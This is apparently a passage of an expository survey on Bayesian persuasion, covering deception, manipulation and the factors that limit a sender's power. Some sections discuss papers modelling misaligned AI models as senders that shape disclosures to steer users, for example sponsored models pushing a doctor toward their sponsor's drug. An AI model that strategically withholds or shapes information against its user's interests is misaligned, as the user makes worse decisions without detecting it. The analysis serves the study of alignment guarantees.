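Her prior must be right too. Suppose she believes 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, but only 20 are. The prosecutor's usual test gives "g" to the 20 guilty defendants and about 34 innocent ones. If she convicts all of these and acquits the rest, she reaches the right verdict in about 66 cases, whereas she would have been right in 80 if she had acquitted everyone.

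Some errors in reasoning don't harm the receiver. A judge who reacts too weakly to evidence convicts only when the evidence is more than strong enough, so a report still can't hurt her. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves that this guarantee also holds for one form of biased updating, however strong the bias. Wishful thinking, however, can harm her. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) finds that a receiver is easier to persuade when she would like to believe what favours the action the sender wants, and that with two states the sender's best rule can then be less informative. For example, suppose a treatment helps 30 patients in 100, and a patient should take it only if it is at least 50 percent likely to help her. If hope leads patients to take it when the true probability is 40 percent, the seller can recommend it to 75 of them. Only 55 of the 100 then make the right choice,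 compared with 70 if they all refused.

If commitment to a report replaces verifiable disclosure by an informed prosecutor, the judge gets 30 fewer verdicts right, although she is no worse off than she would be with no report.

Even a small amount of honest information can hurt the receiver if it changes what the sender tells her afterwards. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) constructs games where this happens. In one, her expected payoff is 2 − 3*μ* when *μ* is below 1/2 and 2*μ* otherwise, where *μ* is the probability she gives to one of two states before the sender speaks. At a prior of 1/2, she expects 1. If a weak preliminary test first moves her belief to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, she expects 0.65 or 1.1, which average 0.875. Blackwell's argument doesn't rule this out, because it holds everything else she will learn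 fixed.

It also covers only one receiver at a time. Two farmers who know that a drought will hit one of their farms, but not which one, can agree to share the loss. If they first learn from a forecast which farm it will be, the lucky one no longer has a reason to agree.

### A ceiling on the receiver's gain

The judge faces one yes-or-no question. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a receiver can gain when she faces many at once. Their sender is an AI agent whose aims differ from its user's, but the mathematics applies to any sender.

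The state is a string of *n* bits. The receiver guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The sender scores a point for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right. He sees the whole string and commits to a reporting rule that she knows. The courtroom example is the case of a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3.

Let *R*₀ be the receiver's average score if she guesses from the prior alone. Several rules may be equally good for the sender, so Yachbes and Tardos take the one that is best for her and call her average score *R*max. They prove that, for every prior,

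*R*max ≤ (*n* + *R*₀) ÷ 2

Full disclosure would give her *n* points, so the sender's best rule gives her at most half of what full disclosure would add. Guessing the more likely value of each bit already gives her at least *n*/2, so *R*max is at most 3/2 times *R*₀.

The proof works out how many points the sender must get and how many that leaves for the receiver. If a bit is 0, only the receiver scores when she guesses 0, and only the sender scores when she guesses 1. If the bit is 1, both score when she guesses 1 and neither does when she guesses 0. So if a bit is 1 with probability *p*, their combined average score from it is at most 1 + *p*.

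Next, Yachbes and Tardos find a rule that always serves the sender fairly well. He draws a fake string from the prior and shows the receiver both strings without saying which is real. She considers them equally likely. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the probability of a 1 is at least 1/2, so she guesses 1, with ties going his way. He fails to score on a bit only if it is 0 in both strings, so his average score from it is

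1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

His best rule must give him at least as many points in total. Subtract those from the combined limit, and her total is at most the sum of 1 − *p* + *p*² over all the bits. When *p* is 0.3, this is 0.79 for each bit, less than halfway from the 0.7 she would score from the prior to the 1 she would score under full disclosure. Algebra shows that it is never more than halfway for any *p*, which proves the bound.

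No prior reaches the ratio of 3/2. That would require *R*₀ to be exactly *n*/2, so every bit would have to be 1 with probability 1/2. But then the sender could get all *n* points by saying nothing, and since their combined points can't exceed 3*n*/2, the receiver would get no more than the *n*/2 she already had.

When the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing. The sender can run the prosecutor's investigation separately on each bit that is probably 0 and say nothing about the others. With ten independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.3, she scores 7 on average with or without his reports, while his average score rises from 0 to 6. She gains only a little when the bits are nearly independent. Suppose every string is at least 1 − *η* times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Her average score with his reports is then at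 most 1 + 2*η* times her score without them, so she gains at most 10 percent when *η* is 0.05.

Correlation can help her because the sender can no longer blur each bit separately. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-bit example, the string is 010111 with probability 0.3, 001000 or 111000 with probability 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 or 100101 with probability 0.1 each. She scores 3.1 on average from the prior. One of the sender's best rules has four reports, each of which leaves her with two equally likely strings:

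| How often | Strings still possible | Her guess | Her average score | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100101 or 100110 | 100111 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 001000 or 010111 | 011111 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 100011 or 111000 | 111011 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 010111 or 111000 | 111111 | 3.5 | 6 |

The receiver's average score rises to 3.9, which is 39/31 (about 1.26) times what she would score using the prior alone. The sender averages 5, which Yachbes and Tardos prove is the most he can get. The example rules out 5/4 as a general limit on the receiver's ratio, but they do not determine where the true limit lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

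However, the sender could get his 5 points by saying nothing. Under the prior, every bit except the third is 1 with probability 1/2, so the receiver guesses 1 five times if she settles ties in his favour. Her score would then stay at 3.1. Her gain therefore depends on the sender choosing the rule that suits her from several that are equally good for him. These results set upper limits on what she can gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. She is guaranteed only to do no worse than she would on her prior.

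### Lying and deception

Since the judge knows the rule, her beliefs are well calibrated, as Kamenica puts it. Half of the defendants she considers 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty. The prosecutor has not altered or withheld any report, but he chose the investigation to win convictions, and it leads her to convict 30 innocent people.

Kamenica and Gentzkow write that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be part of the reason. That follows from Blackwell's argument if harm means doing worse than with no report. But the judge gets 30 fewer verdicts right than she would with full disclosure, even though she reasons perfectly. Her rationality therefore doesn't settle whether the prosecutor has deceived her.

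In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. A message is a *lie* if it has an accepted meaning that is false in the actual state. It is *deceptive* if another message available to the sender would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. It is *damaging* if another message would have led her to an action that was better for her in that state.

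Whether the prosecutor's investigation produces lies depends on what "g" means. If everyone takes it to mean "guilty", it is a lie in the cases of 30 innocent defendants. If it means only "the test came out g", it is true but not the whole truth in Sobel's sense, which requires a message to identify the exact state. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge whether the speakers in eight short stories were lying. Their judgments depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement was false. The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty, so by that standard he isn't lying, whatever "g" means.

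Deception needs no agreed meanings, only a comparison of beliefs. Formally, message *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, which leaves the true state possible, such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

for some *p* below 1. One of Sobel's examples has the same shape as the prosecutor's rule: the sender always sends one message in the first state and sometimes sends it in the second. For an innocent defendant, "i" would make the judge certain of innocence, while "g" leaves her with an equal mixture of that belief and certainty of guilt. So "g" is deceptive about the 30 innocent defendants who get it. It is also damaging, because she convicts them.

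In Sobel's model, though, the sender sees the state and then chooses a message. The prosecutor never had the option of sending "i" about a particular innocent defendant, because the test decided. To apply the definition to him, one has to ask what else he could have done when he chose the test, and the answer depends on the benchmark:

| | 30 guilty, "g" | 30 innocent, "g" | 40 innocent, "i" |
|---|---|---|---|
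| Judge's probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compared with her prior of 0.3 | closer to the truth | further away | closer to the truth |
| Compared with full disclosure | further away | further away | the same |
| Verdict | right | wrong | right |

If full disclosure is the benchmark, even the "g" reports about guilty defendants are deceptive, because a conclusive test would have proved their guilt. That seems too broad if "deceived" is meant as an accusation, since those reports led her to the right verdict and moved her belief towards the truth. Sobel's separate concept of damage applies only to the 30 cases that matter.

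Using the prior as the benchmark avoids this problem, but Sobel rejects it for two reasons. A message could count as deceptive even if the receiver ignores every message, and a sender facing a receiver with odd beliefs might be unable to avoid deceiving her. He also thinks telling someone part of the truth can be deceptive if the sender could have told her all of it, even if that part improves on what she knew.

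On a stricter view, the judge isn't deceived. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them, and who count beliefs as false only if they conflict with the prior and the sender's actual strategy. A receiver who correctly allows for the sender's strategy can't hold such beliefs. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle about a predator that lures its prey by copying their mating signal. If the prey evolve to allow for the predators, the signal no longer misleads them on average, and the post asks whether it is still deceptive.

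These views differ mainly over whether to assess the whole rule or each case. Over 100 defendants, the judge is right about how likely a "g" makes guilt. But for each of the 30 innocent defendants she convicts, the report moves her belief away from the truth and leads to the conviction. Sobel similarly points out that in cheap talk, a rational receiver may know that some messages will mislead her even though she is not deceived on average.

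Consumer law has to choose between these views. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably and materially affects her. Leaving out information can count as deceptive. The car seller's rule materially affects customers whose true value is between 0.4 and 0.7, because they buy a car they would have been better off without. Whether it misleads a reasonable customer depends on whether "reasonable" describes someone who takes claims at face value or someone who works out the seller's strategy, and Sobel notes that it could describe either.

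### Whether the sender has manipulated her

One can accuse the prosecutor of manipulating the judge even if she believes nothing false. He chose what she could learn based on which evidence would produce convictions, so he used her good reasoning for his own purposes.

A common reply is that manipulation works by bypassing or subverting a person's reason, and the prosecutor does neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses the contested case of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate, because she is more likely to agree than if he mentions a 10 percent fatality rate. A perfectly rational patient would respond to both statements in the same way, whereas the prosecutor's investigation is designed for a perfectly rational judge.

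*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a kind of manipulation that works through reasons. One person tries to persuade another of something he believes is true and justified, and deliberately leaves out accurate evidence that he fears would mislead her. She has no compelling reason to expect the omission. An example is a salesman who sincerely thinks a car is right for a customer but keeps quiet about a bad review she has no reason to suspect. The prosecutor doesn't fit this description, because he has no view about whether a particular defendant is guilty, he never saw the evidence he chose not to look for, and the judge knows exactly how he limited the investigation.

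The best defence of the prosecutor's conduct is that the judge knows how he investigates and why. Many manipulators would fail if their targets found out what they were doing, but the prosecutor can publish his methods and motives and still get 60 convictions. Yet knowing his reporting rule doesn't get the judge a better one. She is right equally often whether she follows the report or ignores it. If she was entitled to a better investigation, she is still wronged when he tells her openly that she won't get one.

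A car buyer may have no such entitlement, since the seller doesn't owe her a perfect test, and his best rule leaves her no worse off than if he had told her nothing. The prosecutor is harder to defend, partly because the model's payoffs leave out the defendants. The judge would have acquitted every innocent defendant without his investigation, but with it she convicts 30 of them, although her score is still 70.

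## What reduces the sender's power

The prosecutor can leave the judge no better off because he knows her prior and her threshold, he commits before she does, he has no rival, and he can choose any test. If he loses one of these advantages, he may get fewer convictions and she may get better information, but some of these changes make no difference and some help him.

### When the sender doesn't know the receiver's threshold

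Suppose half of all judges convict at a probability of guilt of 0.5 and the other half only at 0.75. The prosecutor must order his test before he knows which kind of judge he will face. The prior is still 0.3. He can aim his "g" report at either threshold:

| Judge's probability of guilt after "g" | Innocent defendants with "g" | Convictions by a lenient judge | Convictions by a strict judge | Average |
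|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The prosecutor chooses the stricter test and gets 40 convictions. If he had known which judge he faced, he would have got 60 from a lenient judge and 40 from a strict one, or 50 on average.

The lenient judge benefits because the sender doesn't know which judge he faces. She is now right about 90 defendants in 100 instead of 70, because the evidence has to be strong enough to convince the strict judge too. The strict judge gains nothing, because a "g" leaves her exactly at her threshold for convicting.

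The lenient judge's gain depends on how many of her colleagues are strict. If fewer than a third are strict, the prosecutor does better by ignoring those judges and going back to his old test, which leaves the lenient judge with 70 correct verdicts.

The sender wouldn't gain by asking each judge for her threshold and then picking a test to match, because a lenient judge would claim to be strict to get better evidence. Kamenica reports a general result by Kolotilin and colleagues that the sender gains nothing from asking about the receiver's private information when it concerns only her preferences. This can change when the receiver knows something about the state and the sender also sets a price. Li and Shi found that a seller in that position earns more by giving different buyers different information than by giving them all full information.

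### When the receiver has evidence of her own

A judge may also form her own impression of the defendant. Suppose again that every judge convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and that 60 percent of guilty defendants and 40 percent of innocent ones make a bad impression. Without a report, a bad impression raises her probability of guilt only from 0.3 to 0.39, so she still acquits everyone.

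Even so, the judge's impressions make the prosecutor's usual test less effective. After a "g", her belief is exactly at her threshold for convicting, so she acquits anyone who then makes a good impression, and he gets 30 convictions instead of 60. His best response is a test that gives "g" to only 20 innocent defendants. Her belief after "g" is then 0.6, and a good impression lowers it to exactly 0.5, so she still convicts. He gets 50 convictions and she is right 80 times. Her impressions gain her 10 correct verdicts because he has to allow for them, even though they never change a verdict, with or without his report.

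The judge's ability to check the report has a similar effect. Suppose that after hearing it, she can order a conclusive check that costs her a fifth of what a right verdict is worth. She orders one whenever her probability of guilt is between 0.2 and 0.8. If she checks, she convicts only the guilty, so the prosecutor prefers to make her confident enough to convict without checking. He gives "g" to the 30 guilty defendants and, on average, 7.5 innocent ones, which makes her probability of guilt 0.8 when she hears "g". She convicts 37.5 defendants and judges 92.5 correctly, without ever ordering a check.

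Matyskova, whose work Kamenica summarises, shows that one can always analyse such cases as if the receiver never checks. The threat of a check cannot help the sender, and it can't hurt this judge, because she gained nothing from the prosecutor's original test. But if a check costs more than half the value of a right verdict, she would never order one, whatever she believed, and the prosecutor would get his 60 convictions back.

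### When the two sides start from different beliefs

The prosecutor has less power over a judge who is more sceptical of guilt than he is. Suppose he thinks 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, while she thinks only 10 are. Both understand the test and reason correctly, but she will convict on a "g" only if at most one innocent defendant in nine gets one. By his own estimate, he can then expect about 38 convictions, instead of the 60 he would expect if she shared his prior. If she thought 40 were guilty, she would convict even on a test that gave a "g" to two-thirds of the innocent, and he would expect about 77.

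Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, work out what a sender can do when the disagreement is open and neither side takes the other's prior as evidence. The two sides' posteriors stay linked. For each state,

receiver's posterior = sender's posterior × (receiver's prior ÷ sender's prior), rescaled so that her posteriors add up to 1

This link between the sender's and receiver's beliefs holds for every test, so once the sender knows what a result would make him believe, he also knows what it would make her believe. He can then use the concave closure as before. The link also means that disagreement gives him no new ways to persuade her, though it can change whether he expects to gain from the ways he already has.

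In the earlier example, the court imposes a fine proportional to the probability of guilt. If the prosecutor and the court share a prior, he can't raise the average fine by investigating. But if the court's prior probability of guilt is 0.2 and his is 0.3, he expects a conclusive investigation to raise the average fine by half, because he thinks it will find guilt more often than the court expects.

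One might think that a sender should keep quiet if the receiver already believes too much in his favour. Alonso and Câmara show that this is usually a mistake. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new policy, and his effort equals the benefit he expects from it. She can run a pilot study first. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and they disagree about the chances:

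| Benefit of the policy | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

He is far more enthusiastic than she thinks he should be. If the study revealed the true benefit, she would expect his effort to fall from 1.7 to 1.1. Instead she designs a study that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, two possibilities remain, and he considers 2 much more likely than the other, so his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks this second result has a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

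She expects the study to work because their disagreement about the middle case is the most useful to her. She thinks that case is unlikely and he doesn't, so she expects to disappoint him less often than he expects to be disappointed. If there were only two possible benefits, she would have no such case to single out, and she would consider any result that made him more optimistic less likely than he did.

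Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states, a sender can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors, provided that the receiver's action equals her expectation of the state and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action. But these gains are calculated using the sender's own prior. If the bureaucrat's probabilities are correct, the favourable result comes up 60 percent of the time and his average effort is 1.7, the same as without the study. Open disagreement gives almost any sender a reason to try persuasion, but whether it gives him more influence depends on whose prior is correct, which Alonso and Câmara deliberately leave open.

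### When the sender doesn't know the prior

A sender may also know less than the receiver about how common each state is. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor facing an experienced judge. The judge knows what share of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor knows only that the court has been convicting 40 percent of defendants.

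From this he can work out that between 20 and 70 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The figure is 20 if earlier prosecutors pushed for as many convictions as possible, because then half of the 40 convicted were guilty and none of the 60 acquitted were. It is 70 if they were as reluctant as possible to convict, because then all 40 convicted were guilty and so were half of the 60 acquitted.

The safest test for the prosecutor is the one that would be best if 20 percent of defendants were guilty. It gives "g" to every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent, and it guarantees him at least the 40 percent conviction rate of his predecessors. If the true share is 30 percent, he gets 47.5 convictions per 100 defendants, and the judge reaches 82.5 correct verdicts. That is 12.5 fewer convictions and 12.5 more correct verdicts than if he had known the share. A prosecutor who guessed 30 percent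 and used the usual test would get no convictions if the true share were 20 percent, because the judge's belief in guilt after "g" would reach only 0.37.

This solution depends on having only two states. A lower share of guilty defendants is then always worse for the prosecutor, so he can design his test for the lowest share the data allow. With two actions and more than two states, the data allow many "lowest" priors that can't be ranked, and the best test for any one of them is not the best for the others. Rosenthal proves that no test is then guaranteed to do as well as whatever produced the past decisions. The sender would first have to learn more about the prior, for instance the exact probability of each state in which the receiver strictly prefers the action the sender dislikes.

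A sender who plans for the worst case can also choose a test quite unlike the prosecutor's. Kamenica cites work by Kosterina on a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and assumes it will be the one least favorable to him for whatever test he picks. When the receiver takes an action this sender dislikes, she is not always certain that it is right, as she would be under the prosecutor's test.

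### When the sender can learn about the receiver

A sender's ignorance of what the receiver knows protects the receiver only while it lasts. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who deals with the same kind of receiver many times. In its example, a shopping platform knows how good each product is and chooses what to reveal to customers, who also read an independent review site. The platform sees only whether customers buy, not what they read.

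The sender learns by experiment. In the courtroom, he would vary his test so that "g" leaves the judge's belief at different levels, then watch the verdicts. With the impressions described above, she convicts nobody when the test leaves her belief below 0.4. At 0.4 she begins to convict defendants who make a bad impression, so the conviction rate jumps to 60 percent among the guilty and 40 percent among the innocent. At 0.6 both rates jump to 100 percent. From the positions and sizes of the jumps, the sender can work out how informative her impressions are. Vurankaya and Topcu's method looks for such jumps along a single line of beliefs, so it doesn't have to search through regions whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

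Over *T* rounds, the sender's total loss compared with someone who knew the outside source from the start grows roughly in proportion to *T* to the power 3/4. His average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. He must also know the prior, both sides' payoffs and how many different messages the outside source can send, and he must see the true state in every round. Once he has the data, calculating the final rule can take exponential time.

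The result holds only if the outside source never changes. If the receiver switches review sites, part of what the sender has learned becomes useless. Even a sender who has learned everything has to allow for the receiver's source. The judge with the weak impressions is right 80 times, whether or not the prosecutor had to discover them by trial and error.

### When the receiver commits first

The judge would do much better if she could commit first. Suppose she commits to acquitting everyone unless the prosecutor orders a test that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty. That test gets him 30 convictions and any other gets him none, so he orders it. More generally, if one action is the worst for the sender in every state, and the receiver can commit to taking it unless he tells her everything, he can do no better than full disclosure.

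The judge may not want to carry out her threat, however. Suppose she has announced it but isn't bound by it, and the prosecutor still uses a test that incriminates 29 innocent defendants. She is right 71 times if she convicts everyone the test incriminates, but only 70 times if she acquits everyone as threatened. She will therefore convict, and a prosecutor who expects this can ignore the threat.

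Carrying out the threat hurts the judge more when she would convict by default. Suppose 60 defendants in 100 are guilty. Refusing to listen to the prosecutor is no threat, because she would then convict everyone. She would have to threaten to acquit everyone instead, and if she did so, she would be right in 40 cases rather than 60.

A standard of proof is a milder and more familiar commitment. Kamenica mentions a model by Tsakas and colleagues in which the receiver can reduce her own payoff from certain actions. If a rule heavily penalizes the judge for convicting on weaker evidence, she might convict only when she is at least 90 percent sure of guilt, instead of 50 percent. The prosecutor can then incriminate only about 3 innocent defendants, and the judge is right about 97 times in 100. She doesn't have to punish a prosecutor whose evidence falls short, because she would no longer want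 to convict on it. But the available evidence must be able to meet the standard. If no test can make her more than 80 percent sure, a 90 percent standard means she convicts nobody and is back to 70 right verdicts.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the standard model combines two advantages that are better treated separately. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and he makes the first proposal. They compare Bayesian persuasion to an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Similarly, a receiver can deny the sender any benefit from his information by ignoring him, but she gains nothing by doing so once he has committed.

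In their account, a receiver who will meet the sender again can first announce a "satisfaction check". She follows his reports only if his reporting rule meets some condition, and otherwise acts on her prior. She could require him to always report the state honestly, or require that her expected payoff be at least as high as his. In the courtroom, the judge's average payoff under the prosecutor's best test is 0.7 and his is 0.6, so the test passes a check that compares payoffs even though she gains nothing from it. Requiring honesty would get her full disclosure, as long as she could stick to the requirement.

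When both sides can make proposals, Lin and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a bargain. They draw on Rubinstein's model, in which the players take turns making offers and both value a payoff one round later at the same fraction *δ* of its present value. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + *δ*) of the total, which is all of it when *δ* is zero and close to half when both players are patient (*δ* near 1).

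Lin and colleagues tested the comparison by using language models to calculate equilibria. They instructed the models to be rational and self-interested, and first gave them 62 bargaining and persuasion problems with known solutions. Some problems were stated as pure mathematics and others as stories about grading students or selling products. Of five models, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with answers that had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the known solutions. The other three scored below 0.5.

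They then ran repeated persuasion problems, which have no agreed solution, 12 times each. In the purely mathematical version, a proposer could get at most 0.67, and an even split would give each side 0.33. When o3 played with fixed roles, the proposer averaged 0.66. When the roles alternated, the final proposer averaged 0.49. Lin and colleagues conclude that alternating offers lead to fairer outcomes, as they do in bargaining. The results suggest this, but 0.49 is only about halfway to an even split, and the same model came closer in the matching bargaining problem, where the figure was 0.40. The tests also cover only what two models calculate when told to be rational, so they don't show that a real receiver could hold out for a better rule.

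### When several senders compete

A judge normally hears from a defence lawyer too. If the defence can also order tests, the prosecutor may no longer be able to leave the judge with a level of doubt that suits the prosecution.

Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their model to several senders who choose their rules at the same time, with a receiver who sees all the reports. Each sender can choose any rule, including one that makes his reports depend on the others' reports in any way. Kamenica explains that a set of posteriors is an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain by revealing more at any of them. This means that every sender's payoff must equal its concave closure at each of those posteriors.

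The prosecutor is content to stop if the judge's probability of guilt is 0, or if it is at least 0.5. The defence lawyer, who wants an acquittal whatever the truth, is content to stop if it is below 0.5, or if it is exactly 1. Only 0 and 1 satisfy both of them, so the judge learns the truth about every defendant. If the prosecutor ran his usual test, the defence would order a further test on the 60 defendants with a "g", since any new evidence in their favour would get some of them acquitted. If the defence tried to leave the judge's probability at 0.3, the prosecutor would investigate further.

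Two prosecutors would not give the judge this protection. Neither gains by revealing more when her belief is 0 or 0.5, so 60 convictions remain an equilibrium outcome. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because once one sender reveals everything, the other can't undo it, but the judge can't be sure of getting it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also compare competition with collusion, where the senders jointly choose what maximises their total payoff. In their model, collusion never reveals strictly more than competition. But the two can reveal different information, and then some receivers would be better off under collusion. The result does not cover equilibria in which senders choose their rules at random.

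Whether senders can reveal more by colluding than by competing depends on what each of them can reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add enough information on his own to reach any feasible outcome that is more informative. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that collusion never reveals more than competition, whatever the senders' preferences.

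Competition between senders can leave buyers with less information than collusion would. Suppose two firms can each test only their own product, and each test would, on average, lower the profit of the firm that runs it by 2 and raise the other firm's by 3. Acting alone, neither firm runs its test. If they colluded, they would run both tests and each would gain 1. If each firm could test the other's product, it would do so, and buyers would learn everything without collusion.

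The order in which senders move also matters. Kamenica reports that Li and Norman studied senders who act one after another. Adding a sender who moves first can't make the outcome strictly less informative, but adding one who moves later can.

### Rivals whose biases cancel out

The prosecutor and the defence lawyer want opposite verdicts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) looks for a condition that can protect a receiver when her senders' interests partly overlap. The receiver is a person who consults AI models from several companies. Each company commits to a rule for how its model will converse, and she knows the rules and chooses how to question the models.

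The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, plus a constant, is within a small error *ε* of her own payoff for every action and state. This means her payoff is close to the *convex hull* of theirs, which can be true even if no single company shares her interests.

Collina and colleagues' example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. To put numbers on it, suppose there are two drugs and only one suits each patient. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug. Each company's model also gets 1 when she does, but it gets a bonus of 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug:

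| Prescription | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, and it is right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Drug A, and it is wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug B, and it is right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Drug B, and it is wrong | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average is always exactly 1 more than the doctor's payoff, so *ε* is zero. Either model alone would steer her badly. If drug A suits 30 patients in 100, model A would use the prosecutor's strategy and get her to prescribe it to 60 of them. With both models available, she prescribes the right drug every time, provided that the models can identify it.

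By the theorem, the doctor's payoff in every equilibrium is at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2*ε*. To prove this, suppose one company switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would use. The doctor would then learn her best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever company had switched. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise either. That average moves with the doctor's payoff, apart from an approximation error of up to *ε*. She could therefore gain at most 2*ε* from the switch, because the error enters once for the outcome before it and once for the outcome after it.

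The guarantee weakens quickly if the biases don't cancel. Suppose some patients need a third drug, C, whose maker sponsors no model. The average now includes a bonus of 1 for prescribing A or B and none for C. No choice of weights brings the error below 0.5, and the guarantee subtracts twice the error, so the doctor is guaranteed nothing.

Collina and colleagues' condition is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. The payoffs of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer don't depend on guilt, so no average of them resembles the judge's, but competition between them still leads to full disclosure.

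The theorem also assumes that all the models see the same evidence and that a single aligned model could tell the user exactly which action is best for her. Collina and colleagues relax the second assumption so that an aligned model need only give her good estimates of each action's value. But they then require her to report her own estimates honestly and to choose by *quantal response*, which means that she takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. A number *λ* measures how strongly she favours better actions.

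Her guarantee then falls by up to e^(4*λη*) − 1, where *η* is the largest error in the estimates. She also loses at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions, divided by *λ*, from choosing imprecisely. A higher *λ* makes her choices better but magnifies the effect of errors. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a *λ* of 20, she loses at most 0.12 from imprecise choice. If the estimates are accurate to 0.001, she loses at most about 0.08 from errors. If they are accurate only to 0.01, the formula gives a loss of more than 1, so the guarantee is empty.

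In another version, the user tries all the models and then relies only on the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues show that their result then requires no assumption about the evidence, though it still requires the condition on payoffs. Any company could win her business by offering the rule an aligned model would use, and the outcome would be the same whichever company did. Gradwohl and colleagues earlier found that competition to be the chosen sender can force full disclosure, but they assumed that the senders are unsure of each other's payoffs and that any of them might be perfectly aligned with the receiver.

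Collina and colleagues also tested whether an average of imperfect models can come closer to a user's values than any single model does. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios with one prompt, which represented the user, and with up to 100 rephrasings of it, which represented slightly misaligned models. They ran a similar test with film ratings, and they compared language models' answers with people's in opinion surveys. In each case, the best weighted average came substantially closer to the target than the best single model. In simulations of the game in which the user picks one model, she always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

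The rephrased prompts are a favourable test because errors in random directions tend to cancel, while errors shared by all the models do not. If every company would like its users to spend more money, every weighted average of their payoffs includes that preference, and adding more models of the same kind will not remove it. The survey data are better evidence, since nobody designed those models to scatter around a particular person's opinions. But matching a person's survey answers does not show that the models have no stake in what she does.

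### When someone limits the sender's choice of rule

A court could also restrict which tests the prosecutor may use. If it accepts only tests that incriminate at most one innocent defendant in ten, he will choose one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 7 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge will be right 93 times in 100. As with a high standard of proof, the restriction works only if a test this accurate exists.

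Requiring the prosecutor to use either a conclusive test or none also works only if he wants to investigate. If 60 defendants in 100 are guilty, the judge convicts everyone by default, so he will choose no test and she will convict 40 innocent people. To prevent this, the court would have to order him to investigate.

Ichihashi studied a limit on how much the sender can find out. The sender may still report as vaguely as he likes, but he cannot reveal more than the limit lets him learn. The receiver can gain from such a limit if the information kept from the sender would mainly help him pick out cases where their interests differ.

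Suppose a surgeon advises 100 patients on whether to have an operation. Thirty need it. Another 30 don't need it but would recover without trouble, so he would gain from the fee. The other 40 don't need it and would have complications that cost him more than the fee. He gains 1 from each operation on a patient in the first two groups and loses 1 from each operation on a patient in the third. A patient gains 1 from an operation she needs and loses 1 from one she doesn't.

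If his tests reveal everything, he recommends surgery to the 30 patients who need it and the 30 who don't but would recover easily. Half of these patients need it, so they are only just willing to agree, and on average they gain nothing. Now suppose his tests show who needs surgery but can't predict complications. If he recommended it to the 70 who don't need it, he would gain 30 and lose 40, so he recommends it only to those who need it, and every patient gets the right treatment.

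*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) summarises Ichihashi's result that a receiver who restricts the sender's information in advance can get at best what she would get in a "flipped game" where she persuades him. In the surgeon's flipped game, he decides whether to operate and the patients choose what he can find out. They would let him learn only who needs surgery, and he would operate on the same 30 people.

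The summary doesn't apply to every case. If the prosecutor could decide the verdicts, he would convict everyone whatever the judge let him learn, and only 30 verdicts in 100 would be right. The judge gets 70 right by acquitting everyone. Limiting the prosecutor's information doesn't help her do better than that either. Suppose the best test he is allowed is the fallible one that matches 90 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent. He can still report some of the non-matches as matches until the judge is indifferent after a reported match, and she is again right 70 times. The surgeon became honest because he loses from some of the operations that his patients don't need. The prosecutor loses nothing from a wrongful conviction, so the judge has to restrict how vaguely he may report.

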